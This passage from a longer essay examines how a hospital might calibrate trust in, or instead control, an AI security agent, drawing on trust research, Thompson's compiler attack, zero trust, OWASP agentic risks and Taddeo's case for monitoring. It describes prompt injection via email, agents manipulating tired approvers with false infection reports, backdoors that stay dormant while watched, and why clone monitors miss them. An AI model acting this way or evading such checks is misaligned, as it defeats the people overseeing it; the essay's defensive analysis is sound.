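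The calculation assumes that the head of the centre knows the error rates, that every error costs the same, and that she can express harm to patients in dollars. It leaves out the damage that ransomware might do while an analyst is checking. It also assumes that analysts catch 80 per cent of errors however rare the errors are. This is doubtful, because people who monitor a very reliable system alongside other work tend to miss its failures.

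Most importantly, it assumes that no opponent chooses which errors the system makes. An attacker who learned which decisions analysts had stopped checking would target those, whereas software updates don't start to look more like attacks when the checking stops. Lee and See touch on this when they suggest that operators of some systems may need to distinguish an enemy's interference from undirected disturbances.

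### Trust in a contract

An error rate is also of little use until someone has defined what counts as an error. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues (2021) argue that all trust in AI is trust that the system will keep a contract, and that anyone who discusses such trust should state the contract. It can be a plain statement, such as "the agent will isolate only infected computers" or "the agent will not send patient data to the vendor", and need not be a legal document.

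In their definition, a system is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the system to keep the contract if she perceives that it can and accepts vulnerability to its actions. If she perceives no risk, there is no trust. The definition combines Lee and See's concern with capability with Mayer and colleagues' concern with vulnerability.

The contract can matter more than overall accuracy. Jacovi and colleagues compare a model that guesses at random with one that is also right only half the time but whose mistakes follow a pattern. If the hospital had an agent that was usually right about laptops and usually wrong about medical devices, analysts who knew this could trust it about laptops, whereas they could not trust a random guesser about anything.

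Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a vendor's security agent has both good detection and an attractive dashboard, and an analyst trusts the agent because of the dashboard. Her trust is unwarranted even though the agent is trustworthy, because she would still trust it if its detection were poor but the dashboard were the same.

Warranted trust can arise in two ways. A user may follow the system's reasoning and find that it matches her idea of good reasoning, as an analyst might if the agent showed her the suspicious connection that led to its verdict. Or she may rely on tests and past results, as patients rely on a doctor's record of correct diagnoses. In that case she is trusting the tests, which have to resemble the cases the system will handle later, so a vendor's results from office networks are weak grounds for trusting the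 agent with infusion pumps.

To find out how much of someone's trust is warranted, Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring it, making the system more or less trustworthy, and measuring it again. For example, suppose two analysts both rate their trust in the agent at 8 out of 10. The vendor's engineers then secretly alter the agent so that it misses one infection in five. Two weeks later, one analyst's rating has fallen to 4 and the other's is still 8. The first analyst's trust responded to the agent's trustworthiness, and the second's must have had some other source.

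The test measures how much trust changes, but not whether it started at the right level. An analyst whose trust falls from 10 to 6 when it should have fallen from 6 to 2 would do well on the test and still trust the agent too much throughout. Jacovi and colleagues note that some writers call warranted trust "calibrated", but trust can have one property without the other, and the hospital needs both.

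It would also be hard to run the test in a hospital. Secretly damaging an agent that can disconnect a ward could endanger patients. A simulator would be safe, but the analysts would know that no patient could come to harm, and by Jacovi and colleagues' definition there is no trust where people perceive no risk. One compromise would be to alter only the agent's recommendations and have a colleague check each response before it took effect, without telling the analysts. They would still believe that their decisions mattered, but the hospital would be deceiving its own staff.

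### Whether distrust is more than low trust

Lee and See's account of calibration puts trust on a single scale from low to high. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) challenges this by treating distrust as a second dimension, so that low trust is not the same as high distrust. On this view, an analyst who has seen the agent stop a real attack and also cut off a working dialysis computer may have high trust and high distrust at the same time.

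Much of the evidence comes from a questionnaire. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of research on AI systems and their explanations, describes it as a checklist of twelve statements, five of which express distrust. Researchers often reverse the answers to those five and add all twelve into one trust score. People with very different attitudes can then get similar scores. On a scale from 1 to 7, someone who answers 4 to everything scores 48, and someone who answers 6 to everything scores 52. The first person has no strong feelings, while the second strongly agrees both that the system deserves confidence and that it deserves suspicion.

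Spain and colleagues examined the checklist in 2008 using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of answers that rise and fall together. Their results supported two related factors, trust and distrust, over a single one. Researchers have rarely used the distinction since. According to *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), only 6 per cent of papers on human-AI interaction measure and report distrust.

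Schoorman and his co-authors see no need for a separate concept of distrust, and reply that researchers who claimed to study it had merely reversed their measures of trust. *Distrust in (X)AI* (2023) takes this reply seriously and considers whether the two factors might be an artefact of the questionnaire, although its own preliminary results with AI systems also showed two. The worry is reasonable because people often answer negatively worded statements somewhat differently from positive ones, and that alone could make five such statements form a group.

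Evidence that trust and distrust have different effects is stronger, because it is harder to explain by wording alone. Thielsch and colleagues reported in 2018 that trust and distrust in information systems at work influenced different outcomes, but this doesn't show that the same holds for AI agents.

The idea of a contract resolves part of the dispute. The analyst who remembers the dialysis computer may trust the agent to recognise attacks but distrust its ability to spare medical equipment. If so, one scale for each contract would be enough. Jacovi and colleagues also distinguish distrust, the belief that a system will fail, from an absence of trust. They regard distrust as useful when the system's real limits cause it. If the agent can't recognise medical devices, the hospital should want its analysts to distrust its handling of them.

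### Decisions without a known right answer

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object more broadly that researchers misapply calibration to large-world problems, in which people may not know all the options or even what they want. They accept calibration for what decision theorists call small-world problems, in which people know the options and the possible outcomes.

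They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. She takes it, but the path has no trees to shelter under, and she slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust in the tool's measurement of distance was well placed, but this doesn't settle whether she decided well. Instead of delegating to the tool, she could have dealt with her uncertainty by waiting for the fog to clear, turning back or asking a more experienced hiker.

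They argue that calibration requires stable goals and someone who knows whether the AI's output was correct. But using an AI system may change what a person believes or wants, and therefore the standard by which she judges the system. In the hospital, investigators can usually establish later whether a computer was infected. But whether the hospital should have disconnected the maternity ward on a mere suspicion depends on how it weighs a delayed birth record against a possible attack, and on alternatives that nobody may have thought of at the time.

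One reply is that researchers only need a better formal account of appropriate reliance. Guo and colleagues have defined it using statistical decision theory, with known values for each outcome and an optimal decision for comparison. Benk and Sokol answer that this works only once somebody has settled what the decision is about. They admit that their own view has a difficulty, because most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's decision successful, however sound her reasoning had been.

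Another reply uses the idea of a contract. The hiker needed a contract about safety, but the tool was only keeping one about distance. If she had asked what she was trusting it to do, she might have noticed the difference before she set off. This works only for dangers that somebody thinks to include in the contract, so it doesn't fully answer the objection.

The objection is also narrower than the title suggests. Benk and Sokol establish that calibrating trust well doesn't determine what people should aim for. The hospital can calibrate its analysts' trust in the agent's detection of infections, but it still has to decide which wards the agent may never cut off. Benk and Sokol accept that trust is relevant, and they report no experiment in which attention to trust made alignment worse.

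### Measuring the gap during use

Researchers have begun to measure calibration as people work, but the measure that Henrique and Santos (2025) propose in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* can be calculated only afterwards. They take G, the total reward a team would have earned by following the best opinion every time, and subtract g, the reward it actually earned, to find what the team lost through poor calibration. They infer trust from reliance and do not measure attitudes. The standard is severe, because each unchecked error in the hospital would add $5,000 to the loss even at an error rate of 0.2 per cent, where checking every decision would have cost more than it saved.

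Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, tried to track the gap between human trust and machine trustworthiness while people used a chatbot. Fifteen participants, five each on hiring, financial and legal tasks, produced 144 recorded steps. After each answer, a participant accepted or rejected it and rated its reliability and other qualities. The software turned these judgements into a human trust score H between 0 and 1, which depended mostly on whether the participant had accepted the answer.

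The machine's score, M, came from the researchers. It started at 0.925, the language model's result on a general benchmark, and changed when a hidden researcher planted a flaw in an answer or had one corrected. The software then calculated

gap = H − M.

If the gap was larger than a set threshold, between 0.06 and 0.08 depending on the task, it reported over-trust. If the gap was equally far below zero, it reported under-trust. It then displayed a warning or a reassurance, and sometimes the researcher also prompted the chatbot to explain or correct itself.

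In one legal session, a planted flaw lowered M to 0.492 while the participant's score, H, stood at 0.876, a gap of 0.384. H fell to 0.650 at the next step, so the participant had apparently noticed the flaw. But in 16 of 25 such cases, H didn't change at all, even after Ding and colleagues allowed for the one-step delay. The standard warning also had little effect. H stayed the same on 21 of the 26 over-trust steps where that warning appeared alone.

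As in Jacovi and colleagues' test, the researchers changed the system's trustworthiness, and most people's trust did not change. This result may be less discouraging than it seems, because the participants may have missed some of the flaws, and a score that depends mainly on accepting or rejecting an answer can't register small doubts. The participants also saw the trust scores on the screen, which could have influenced their ratings. Ding and colleagues present the findings as evidence about their software, not about its users.

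The software's starting scores had serious problems. The participants' initial scores averaged 0.658, so with M at 0.925, all fifteen sessions began in under-trust before anyone had asked the chatbot a question. The benchmark measured general ability, so it did not show how well the model would handle those particular legal or financial tasks. The human score was also flawed because the researchers had not reverse-scored the questions about privacy concerns and risk aversion, so more worried participants started with higher trust scores.

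Even with better starting values, H and M may not measure anything in the same unit. Ding and colleagues conclude that a future version should compare the evidence behind the two scores instead of subtracting one from the other, and should report no calibration state until it has enough evidence about the task. In the hospital, the head of the centre could not work out from a gap of 0.2 whether to repair the agent or retrain her analysts. She could act on a record showing that the agent had missed two infected pumps and that the analysts had accepted both verdicts.

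## Trust as a dependency that security engineers try to reduce

According to Lee and See, the head of the hospital's security operations centre should trust the agent as much as its performance warrants. A security engineer would first ask why the hospital has to depend on the agent's performance at all, and would try to reduce that dependence, because an attacker can choose which errors the agent makes.

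### Trusted and trustworthy components

A security policy is a short statement of what a system must protect and how, such as "nobody without a clearance may read a classified file". Security engineers call a component trusted if its failure can break the policy, and trustworthy if it won't fail. A night porter who holds the key to the drug store and sells copies of it is trusted but not trustworthy. An alarm can be trustworthy without being trusted if it is reliable but isn't connected to anything.

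Engineers use "trust" and related words in different ways. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, defines trust as "a feeling of certainty (sometimes based on inconclusive evidence)" that a system will not fail or will meet its specifications. However, he classifies components by what they can damage. A trusted component must work flawlessly for the whole system to be secure. A benign component has sensitive permissions, but engineers assume that any harm it does will be accidental. An untrusted component has an unknown or suspicious origin, and engineers treat it as deliberately malicious. Shirey calls a system trustworthy only if someone can validate its behaviour convincingly, for instance by formal analysis or code review.

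The hospital's agent reads text that attackers can write, so a cautious engineer would classify it as untrusted and design the network as if the agent were hostile. The engineer would do this even though the hospital probably thinks of the agent as benign because the vendor means well. Untrusted software can still do useful work inside limits that it can't change.

The practice of reducing how much of a system must be trusted comes from military computing. The US Department of Defense's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria (1985) set out how to judge whether a computer could safely hold secrets. It called the parts that enforce the security policy the "trusted computing base", and required designers to build this base so that the parts outside it "need not be trusted to maintain protection". The base was to be as simple as its job allowed, because confidence in it falls as the code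 grows.

The Department took a more exact set of three requirements from a 1972 report for the US Air Force. The mechanism that checks access to data must resist tampering, run on every access, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. Systems whose makers add security late tend to fail the last requirement, because their protection depends on most of the system, which nobody can test exhaustively. The Department therefore put them in its lower classes.

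The Department describes a rule from the Bell-LaPadula model that lets people safely use a program they don't trust. The program may read only files at or below its own level of secrecy, and write only to files at or above it. Suppose an officer opens a secret file in a text editor that a spy has doctored. The editor can read the file, but it can't copy the contents into an unclassified file for the spy to collect, whatever the spy has hidden in it. In the same model, a "trusted" program is one that is exempt from the restriction on writing. The rule doesn't stop a trusted program from leaking secrets, so somebody has to provide evidence that the program won't.

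Mayer and colleagues also treat trust as accepted exposure to another party. They study when a person is willing to accept that exposure, whereas security engineers look for ways to reduce an organisation's exposure. If the hospital tightened its controls until nothing important depended on the agent, it would no longer need to trust the agent in either sense, and the engineers would consider that a success.

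The definitions also differ on whether anyone has to be aware of the exposure. Under the engineering definition, a forgotten network switch in the hospital's basement is a trusted component if its failure could expose patient records, even though nobody has considered whether they are willing to be vulnerable to it. This definition is better for finding such dependencies, but it does not help in deciding which are reasonable to accept or who is entitled to accept them for the patients.

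The two meanings of "vulnerability" add to the confusion. A computer in a test room may have a serious security flaw, but nobody is vulnerable through it if it holds no data and connects to nothing. The hospital would be vulnerable to an agent that it allowed to disconnect wards, even if the agent had no security flaws. An engineer who hears an organisational researcher recommend "accepting vulnerability" may think this means leaving a flaw unrepaired, which would be bad advice. The researcher means depending on someone, as the engineer does whenever she installs a program she didn't write.

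### Thompson's compiler

In his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984), one of the creators of the Unix operating system, asked how far one should trust a statement that a program contains no Trojan horse, meaning a hidden harmful function. Someone who checks by reading the source code, the text that programmers write, still depends on the compiler, the program that turns source code into the machine code that computers run.

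Programmers usually compile a new version of a compiler with the old one. Thompson first gave a harmless example of what this allows. He wanted the compiler to accept a new symbol for the character with numerical code 11. He wrote the number into the compiler's source once, compiled it, and installed the result. He could then replace the number in the source with the new symbol, because the installed compiler already translated that symbol as 11. Each later version of the compiler would still produce the number, even though it no longer appeared in the source.

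The attack uses the same trick. Thompson altered the compiler so that whenever it compiled Unix's login program, it added a secret password that would let him in as any user. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he made a second alteration that inserted both alterations whenever the compiler compiled a new version of itself. After compiling this source once and installing the resulting compiler, he could delete both alterations from the source. The source of both programs would then be clean, but every new compiler would still contain the attack and make every new login program accept his password.

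Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects a person from untrusted code. He added that he could have attacked other tools the same way, or hardware microcode, where a well-made Trojan horse would be almost impossible to detect. In his subtitle, he suggested that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more.

The conclusion is a little too strong, because David Wheeler later developed a countermeasure that uses a second, unrelated compiler. An investigator compiles the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler hasn't been tampered with, the final output should match it bit for bit, and any difference needs explaining. The investigator still has to assume that the second compiler doesn't contain the same Trojan horse, but an attacker would have to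 corrupt two unrelated compilers instead of one. Wheeler's method reduces the trust required without removing it, which is usually the best that security engineers can do.

An AI agent is harder to check than a compiler, because its behaviour depends mostly on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. The weights have no source code that a reviewer could read for hidden instructions, and researchers have deliberately trained hidden behaviour into models. If the hospital's engineers read every line of the program that runs the model, they would learn which tools the agent can use but little about when it will use them.

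Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, extend Thompson's point to chains of agents, in which one agent's output becomes another's input. In their example, a developer approves a design that one agent wrote, and a second agent writes code from it. When the developer accepts the code, she also depends on the first agent, whose design she may never reread. They argue that models of trust with one trustor and one trustee don't directly address such chains. Their framework is conceptual, and they ran no experiment. In the hospital, if one agent decides which alerts matter and a second recommends what to do about them, an analyst who carefully checks each recommendation still won't see an attack that the first agent dismissed.

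### Zero trust

Hospitals have traditionally defended their networks at the edge. A firewall keeps strangers out, and computers inside it can reach a great deal without further checks. An attacker who gets into one office computer can then move from machine to machine. Zero trust is an approach to network security that tries to prevent this by not granting access merely because a request comes from inside the network. John Kindervag coined the term at the research firm Forrester, but the idea is older. A group called the Jericho Forum was already publicising the limits of perimeter defences in 2004.

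*Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), published by NIST, the US government's standards institute, defines the approach in detail. It advises organisations to assume that an attacker is already on the network. A "policy decision point" determines whether to grant each request for access, and a "policy enforcement point" then allows or blocks it. The aim is to grant only the privileges needed for that request.

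NIST compares the older approach to an airport where passengers pass one security checkpoint and everyone near the gates then counts as trusted. NIST calls such an area an implicit trust zone and wants organisations to make it as small as possible by moving checks closer to what they protect. An airport would do this by putting a checkpoint at the door of each aircraft.

Suppose the hospital's agent sends a request to disconnect a laptop on the children's ward. The decision point would check that the request really comes from the agent, that the agent's server shows no signs of tampering, and that the agent's permission covers this laptop at this time of day. If the agent sent a request to disconnect a second laptop a minute later, the decision point would check again. NIST's rules apply to applications and other non-human entities as well as to people, so they cover an AI agent without a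 special exemption or category.

The name "zero trust" is an overstatement. NIST wants to remove implicit trust, but writes that uncertainty can't be eliminated. The hospital still has to trust the decision point, the system that issues digital identities, and the people who write the access rules. NIST's list of threats to the architecture includes subversion of the decision process, stolen credentials, and the use of non-human entities to administer the architecture. The hospital has a similar administrative job in mind for its agent.

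Zero trust also can't establish whether a permitted action is a good idea, and this weakness matters particularly for AI agents. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in an email telling the agent to disconnect some computers, and the agent obeys. The request comes from the real agent on an untampered server, so every identity check succeeds, and it may fall within the agent's permissions. Zero trust still limits which computers the agent can disconnect.

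### What the hospital has to trust

An engineer would now list everything whose failure could break the hospital's policy. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, has one for AI agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Two entries apply directly to the hospital. As Fidelis Security summarises them, an attacker may change an agent's goal through instructions hidden in a document, email or web page, and an agent may use a permitted tool in an unintended way, such as deleting records it only needed to read. The hospital's full list has at least six items.

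| What the hospital depends on | How it could fail | What reduces the dependence | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The agent behaves well in tests and badly on a particular trigger | Limits enforced outside the agent | Bad decisions within the limits |
| Training data | The agent has learned to regard some attacks as harmless | A second, unrelated detector | Attacks that both miss |
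| Tool connections | A connection allows more than the task needs | Narrow permissions; signed commands | Misuse of the permitted actions |
| Incoming text | An attacker hides instructions in a file or email | Isolating the agent from sensitive systems | False alarms and missed attacks |
| Vendor | It ships a faulty or malicious update | Signed updates; tests before installation | Faults that the tests miss |
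| Person who approves actions | She approves what she hasn't understood | Independent evidence; a second approver | Fatigue, haste and deception |

A digital signature on an update shows that it came from the holder of the vendor's key and that nobody altered it on the way. The hospital therefore no longer has to trust the network or the download server, but it still has to trust the vendor, because a bad update can also carry a valid signature. Shirey similarly notes that a user can verify a digital certificate perfectly while distrusting the organisation that issued it.

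Isolation can reduce the need for trust further. Following Bell and LaPadula's idea, the hospital could let the agent read network records but give it no way to send anything outside. The agent then couldn't send those records to an attacker, whatever hidden behaviour its weights contained. The vendor would object that it needs some data to improve the product, and the hospital would have to decide whether a better product justifies letting data leave.

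Permissions matter most if something outside the agent enforces them. The hospital could put a small control program between the agent and the network, and the program would hold a list of devices that the agent may never disconnect. This program would meet the Air Force report's three requirements if the agent couldn't alter it, if every command had to pass through it, and if it were short enough for the hospital's engineers to check in full.

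The number of items the control program removes depends on the policy. If the policy is "the agent never disconnects a dialysis machine", the program blocks the command regardless of what the weights contain or what an attacker has written. This removes five of the six items, and also the approver if she can't override the program. The hospital has to trust the program and the list of devices instead, because the program won't protect a new dialysis machine that nobody has added to the list. The Department of Defense described the same kind of dependence in 1985, writing that a trusted computing base can enforce a policy only if administrators enter the right settings.

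The control program can't remove the hospital's need to trust the agent to isolate only infected laptops, because the program can't tell whether a laptop is infected. The hospital needs the agent to make that judgement.

A rough calculation shows what a shorter list is worth. If a policy depends on six things and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one fails is

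1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 5.9%.

If the policy depends on only two such things, the chance is about 2 per cent. This calculation is optimistic, because real attackers choose where to attack. UC Berkeley's *CS 161 Notes*, written for a computer security course, compare a strong defence beside a weak one to an expensive deadbolt on a screen door. If the hospital checks the vendor's updates rigorously but lets the agent obey instructions in emails, the checks will achieve little.

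According to the Berkeley notes, least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the permissions its job requires, doesn't make a failure less likely but can reduce the expected harm from one. OWASP extends the rule to what it calls "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as granting an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. The addition is useful because two agents with the same permissions can have different degrees of autonomy. Both may have permission to disconnect laptops, but one may do so at any time and the other only when an analyst has opened an investigation. TechRepublic also reports that many agents inherit the credentials of a person or another system. At the hospital, this would give the agent every permission its administrator has, and investigators couldn't easily tell whether the agent or the administrator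 had disconnected a ward.

### The person who approves

Hospitals often respond to a risky action by requiring a person to approve it. The hospital then has to trust that person too, and attackers can exploit this. OWASP's ninth entry, "human-agent trust exploitation", covers attacks that Microsoft says abuse "user trust and authority bias" to obtain unsafe approvals or sensitive information. Authority bias is the tendency to defer to whoever seems to know best. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* lists deception, emotional manipulation and fake explanations as methods. An attacker without access to the pharmacy's server might get the agent to report, in convincing detail, that the server is infected and that patients will be in danger unless someone disconnects it within five minutes. A tired analyst could then disconnect the server for the attacker.

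For this risk, PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09* recommends explicit human confirmation, logs that nobody can alter, records of where content came from, checks that the agent is following its plan, and warnings that visually distinguish high-impact actions. PointGuard AI sells products of this kind, but the measures are sensible. Confirmation is the weakest of them, since the attack works by obtaining a confirmation. A second approval request gives the analyst no new information if it repeats the agent's explanation.

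The "trusted path", an older idea from military computing, would help more. The Department of Defense and Shirey both describe it as a channel through which a person deals directly with the trusted computing base and which other software can't imitate. In the hospital, the control program would produce the approval screen, and the agent couldn't write on it. The analyst would see the actual command, the name of the server and the fourteen wards that use it. She would know what she was about to disconnect, though she might still believe the agent's false story about an infection.

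Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, points out that a person can satisfy a rule that requires only her approval without understanding what she approves. Several coding agents, for example, ask users to approve commands whose consequences they cannot realistically assess in time. He proposes that every consequential decision come with the condition under which it would have gone differently, in a form that someone else can test. The hospital's agent might report, "I would not recommend disconnecting this server if the new file on it carried the manufacturer's signature." The analyst can then look for the signature herself. The agent could give a false condition, but a check might expose it. Lumbroso supports the proposal mostly with episodes from his own projects, which he calls illustrations, so it is not yet clear whether it would help an analyst on a night shift.

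### What the limits cost

An obvious objection to these limits is that they make the agent slower and less useful. If every isolation has to wait for an analyst while ransomware spreads, the hospital has bought an expensive tool that only sends her alerts. The limits also do harm that nobody records. If a limit stops the agent from saving a ward, people will probably blame the ransomware, whereas there will be an investigation if the agent disconnects a ward by mistake.

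The objection is right that limits have a price, and the hospital can try to estimate it. Suppose the agent may isolate no more than five computers in ten minutes without approval. An attacker who took over an unlimited agent could disconnect every ward and cause $20 million in losses, whereas with the limit he would cause $500,000 before analysts stopped him. The limit also slows the response to real outbreaks, which costs an average of $150,000 a year. If q is the probability that an attacker takes over the agent in a given year, the limit is worth having when

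q × ($20,000,000 − $500,000) > $150,000, or equivalently q > 0.77%.

The limit is therefore worth its cost if the hospital expects a takeover more often than about once in 130 years. But if slower responses cost $1 million a year, q would have to exceed 5.1 per cent, and the head of the centre might reasonably prefer a looser limit. As with the agent's error rate, a rough estimate of q is enough unless it is close to the threshold.

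Many limits also have almost no drawbacks. An agent that sorts alerts doesn't need permission to delete records, so the hospital can remove that permission without affecting the agent's work. Not every check needs a person, either. The control program can compare a command with a list in a fraction of a second, and NIST asks designers to minimise such delays while maintaining access for those who need it.

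Security engineers can also reply that limits often let an agent act faster. If nothing outside the agent prevents it from touching the dialysis machines, the head of the centre has good reason to make it ask before every action. Once the control program protects those machines, she can let the agent isolate office laptops at night without asking anyone, because the hospital could survive its worst mistake and reverse it by morning.

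This reply is convincing for laptops but much less so for the medication system, where ransomware and a wrong shutdown are both dangerous. The hospital is exposed to the ransomware until a person responds if the control program forbids the agent to shut the system down, and to the agent's mistakes and anyone who can induce them if it allows the shutdown. The hospital could keep a recent copy of the drug orders on a separate computer that the agent can't reach, so that nurses would still have them after a ransomware attack or a wrong shutdown.

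## The case for controlling AI in cybersecurity instead of trusting it

Security engineers limit what the hospital's agent can damage because any component may fail or come under attack. In *Trusting artificial intelligence in cybersecurity is a double-edged sword*, Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi (2019) give similar advice, which they derive from a philosophical definition of trust. Taddeo and Floridi were philosophers at the Oxford Internet Institute, and McCutcheon worked for a British defence laboratory. Governments were starting to draft standards for "trustworthy" AI, but the three thought trustworthiness was the wrong aim for cybersecurity.

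They expect AI to detect threats, respond to attacks and help systems keep working despite faulty input. But they argue that organisations should delegate these tasks without trusting the AI that performs them.

### The argument in steps

1. To trust a system with a task is to delegate the task with no control, or very little, over how the system carries it out.
2. Trust is justified only if the trustor can assess the system's trustworthiness. This combines the probability that the system will behave as expected, given its past behaviour, with the risk to the trustor if it doesn't.
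3. Attackers can change an AI system's behaviour without anyone noticing, and testers can't try every input that might fool it. A good record therefore doesn't show that the system will withstand the next attack, or that nobody has already tampered with it.
4. It follows that nobody can properly assess the trustworthiness of AI in cybersecurity, so trust in it is unjustified.
5. Delegation can still be worthwhile if people keep some control over the task, including the power to stop it.

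Taddeo and colleagues support the claim about hidden attacks with examples. In one study, adding 8 per cent of false data to the training set of a drug-dosing system changed half the patients' doses by about 75 per cent. In another, researchers trained a neural network on pictures of stop signs that carried a special sticker and the label "speed limit", and the network then misread any stop sign with that sticker. Such a hidden association is called a backdoor, and a system that has one behaves normally until the trigger appears. If the hospital's agent had a backdoor that made it dismiss one kind of attack, its record could still look excellent for years.

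Trust in the agent can be justified even if nobody can properly assess it. By Coleman's rule, the head of the hospital's security operations centre only needs to know whether the probability that the agent is right exceeds L / (L + G), where L is the possible loss and G the possible gain, not the exact probability. If wrongly isolating an office laptop costs $50 and rightly isolating one saves $950, the agent has to be right more than 5 per cent of the time. She can be fairly sure of that even if she allows for some tampering, provided that an attacker couldn't make the agent isolate every laptop at once. For the medication system, where a wrong shutdown could do far more harm, the threshold is much higher and her uncertainty matters more. *On the Risks of Trusting Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a follow-up chapter, asks to what extent trust is justified, which allows the answer to differ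 between tasks.

### Three requirements, and agents built on bought-in models

In 2019, Taddeo and colleagues proposed three requirements for what they call "reliable" AI, meaning AI that can do the task but that people should still monitor and control. Security vendors had not yet begun to build agents on other companies' general language models, and the requirements do not all fit such agents equally well.

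In-house development means that a reliable supplier designs and trains the model and collects, checks and stores the data itself. Taddeo and colleagues want this because, they write, the most common attacks on AI exploit commercial services that help firms build it. For example, an attacker who breaks into a cloud service may reach both the model and its training data.

The vendor of the hospital's agent can't fully comply if it rents its language model, because it didn't choose the training data and the AI company may not let the vendor see them. In *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025) describe an assistant they trained over two years on security events and mock attacks. They started from a ChatGPT-based model, so even this careful team controlled only the later training.

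Taddeo and colleagues also consider it essential that suppliers develop models specifically for the task at hand. A general language model fails that condition, even if, as the vendor might reply, the AI company developed it in-house.

Strict compliance could make the hospital less safe. A small vendor that trained its own model would probably end up with a worse detector, and it might guard its data less well than a large AI company does. Very large firms could comply most easily. Google, for example, built a security model called Sec-PaLM, which Mohsin and colleagues note incorporates data from Mandiant and VirusTotal, two security businesses Google owns. If only firms of that size could meet the standard, hospitals would depend on very few suppliers.

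Adversarial training sets one AI system to attack another, which learns from the attacks. According to Taddeo and colleagues, the value of adversarial training depends on how refined the attacking model is. Language model makers do some of this training, but they are unlikely to have included malware disguised as an update for an infusion pump. The hospital's vendor could simulate that attack, but if it can't retrain the model, it can only change the agent's instructions or filter what the agent reads. For a rented model, much of the adversarial training is therefore reduced to adversarial testing, which is still worth requiring in the contract.

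The remaining requirement is constant monitoring. The provider runs a clone of the agent in controlled conditions and puts it through regular mock attacks to establish how the agent should behave. If the deployed agent departs from this baseline by more than a set threshold, the provider gets an alert. Taddeo and colleagues think even a threshold of zero might be practical for systems that meet the other two requirements, because small differences should then be rare.

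A threshold of zero would not suit most agents built on language models, because they can give different answers to the same question. Mohsin and colleagues cite a study in which security teams faced 4,484 alerts a day. If the agent and its clone disagreed by chance on 1 per cent of these, the hospital would get about 45 false alarms a day about the agent, on top of the alerts. A looser threshold could miss an attack, because, as Taddeo and colleagues acknowledge, a skilled attacker may need only a very small change in behaviour.

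The clone also can't reveal a backdoor that was in the model before the provider copied it. If both systems receive the file with the trigger, they misbehave in the same way and show no difference. If only the deployed agent receives it, any difference in behaviour is hard to interpret because the inputs were different too. With a rented model, the agent and the clone may also send their requests to the same company's servers, where one bad update would change both.

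A clone is more useful against tampering after deployment. Many agents keep notes on earlier cases. An attacker who planted a false note, such as "traffic to this address is harmless", could mislead an agent for months. A clone without the note would judge the same traffic differently.

Taddeo and colleagues accept that these measures may cost too much for an average commercial product, and that smaller firms may adopt only some of them. They want the full set for national security and defence, and call it an essential precondition for protecting critical infrastructure. This is a problem for the hospital, because they count hospitals as critical infrastructure, but few could pay for a purpose-built model and a permanent clone.

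### Whether a monitored agent is a trusted one

Suppose the head of the centre lets the agent isolate office laptops at night while an analyst watches a live list of its actions and can switch the agent off.

By Taddeo and colleagues' definition, the hospital is not trusting the agent, because it has kept control. Taddeo's earlier paper *Trusting Digital Technologies Correctly* described trust as a property of relations, such as delegation or purchasing, that changes how they occur. The hospital can therefore delegate a task with or without trust. *Human-AI interactions* (Donati, 2024) quotes Taddeo's phrase for trusting technology, "delegating and refraining from supervision". Taddeo and colleagues call delegation under control "reliance", but other researchers use that word for any use of a system, supervised or not, so "controlled delegation" is clearer.

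By Mayer and colleagues' definition, the head of the centre can trust the agent even while the analyst watches it. She trusts it if she would leave the permission in place when the analyst went home ill and nobody could replace him.

Monitoring still matters in their account. When they discuss how to measure risk taking in the relationship, they give monitoring as an example of not taking risk. This is consistent with their definition. A manager may be willing to leave an employee alone with the accounts but check them every week because the auditors insist, and so take less risk than her trust would allow.

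So far, the dispute is mostly about the meaning of "trust", since both groups could agree on every fact about the analyst, the live list and the off switch. They differ more seriously about what to do when supervision is impractical. Mayer and colleagues wrote that trust must then replace supervision, as in self-managed teams. Taddeo and colleagues would not have a hospital use an AI agent for security if it couldn't monitor the agent.

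There is a case for treating software more strictly than staff. Mayer and colleagues cite a suggestion that closely watched employees may take the surveillance as a sign of distrust and retaliate. The hospital can monitor its agent without that worry.

Mayer and colleagues' warning about strict controls applies less to ordinary software than to employees, though an attacker could design a backdoor that stays inactive while an analyst is logged in. A more common problem is that people correct the agent's mistakes before anyone else sees them. Suppose the agent proposes 200 isolations in a year, and analysts approve the 180 good ones and reject the 20 bad ones. The hospital's incident records will contain 180 isolations and no mistakes. A manager who reads only those records may conclude that the agent no longer needs approval, although one in ten of its proposals was wrong. The hospital should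 therefore also record the agent's proposals and which ones the analysts rejected.

### Exposure that control leaves in place

The choice of words matters less when people can't check an action before it does harm. Checking 4,484 alerts a day at three minutes each would take about 224 hours of work, or 28 analysts on eight-hour shifts. In the study that Mohsin and colleagues cite, overloaded teams ignored 67 per cent of their alerts. Taddeo and colleagues report a Microsoft finding that 60 per cent of attacks in 2018 lasted less than an hour, so an analyst who read the agent's log each morning would learn of most night-time attacks after they were over.

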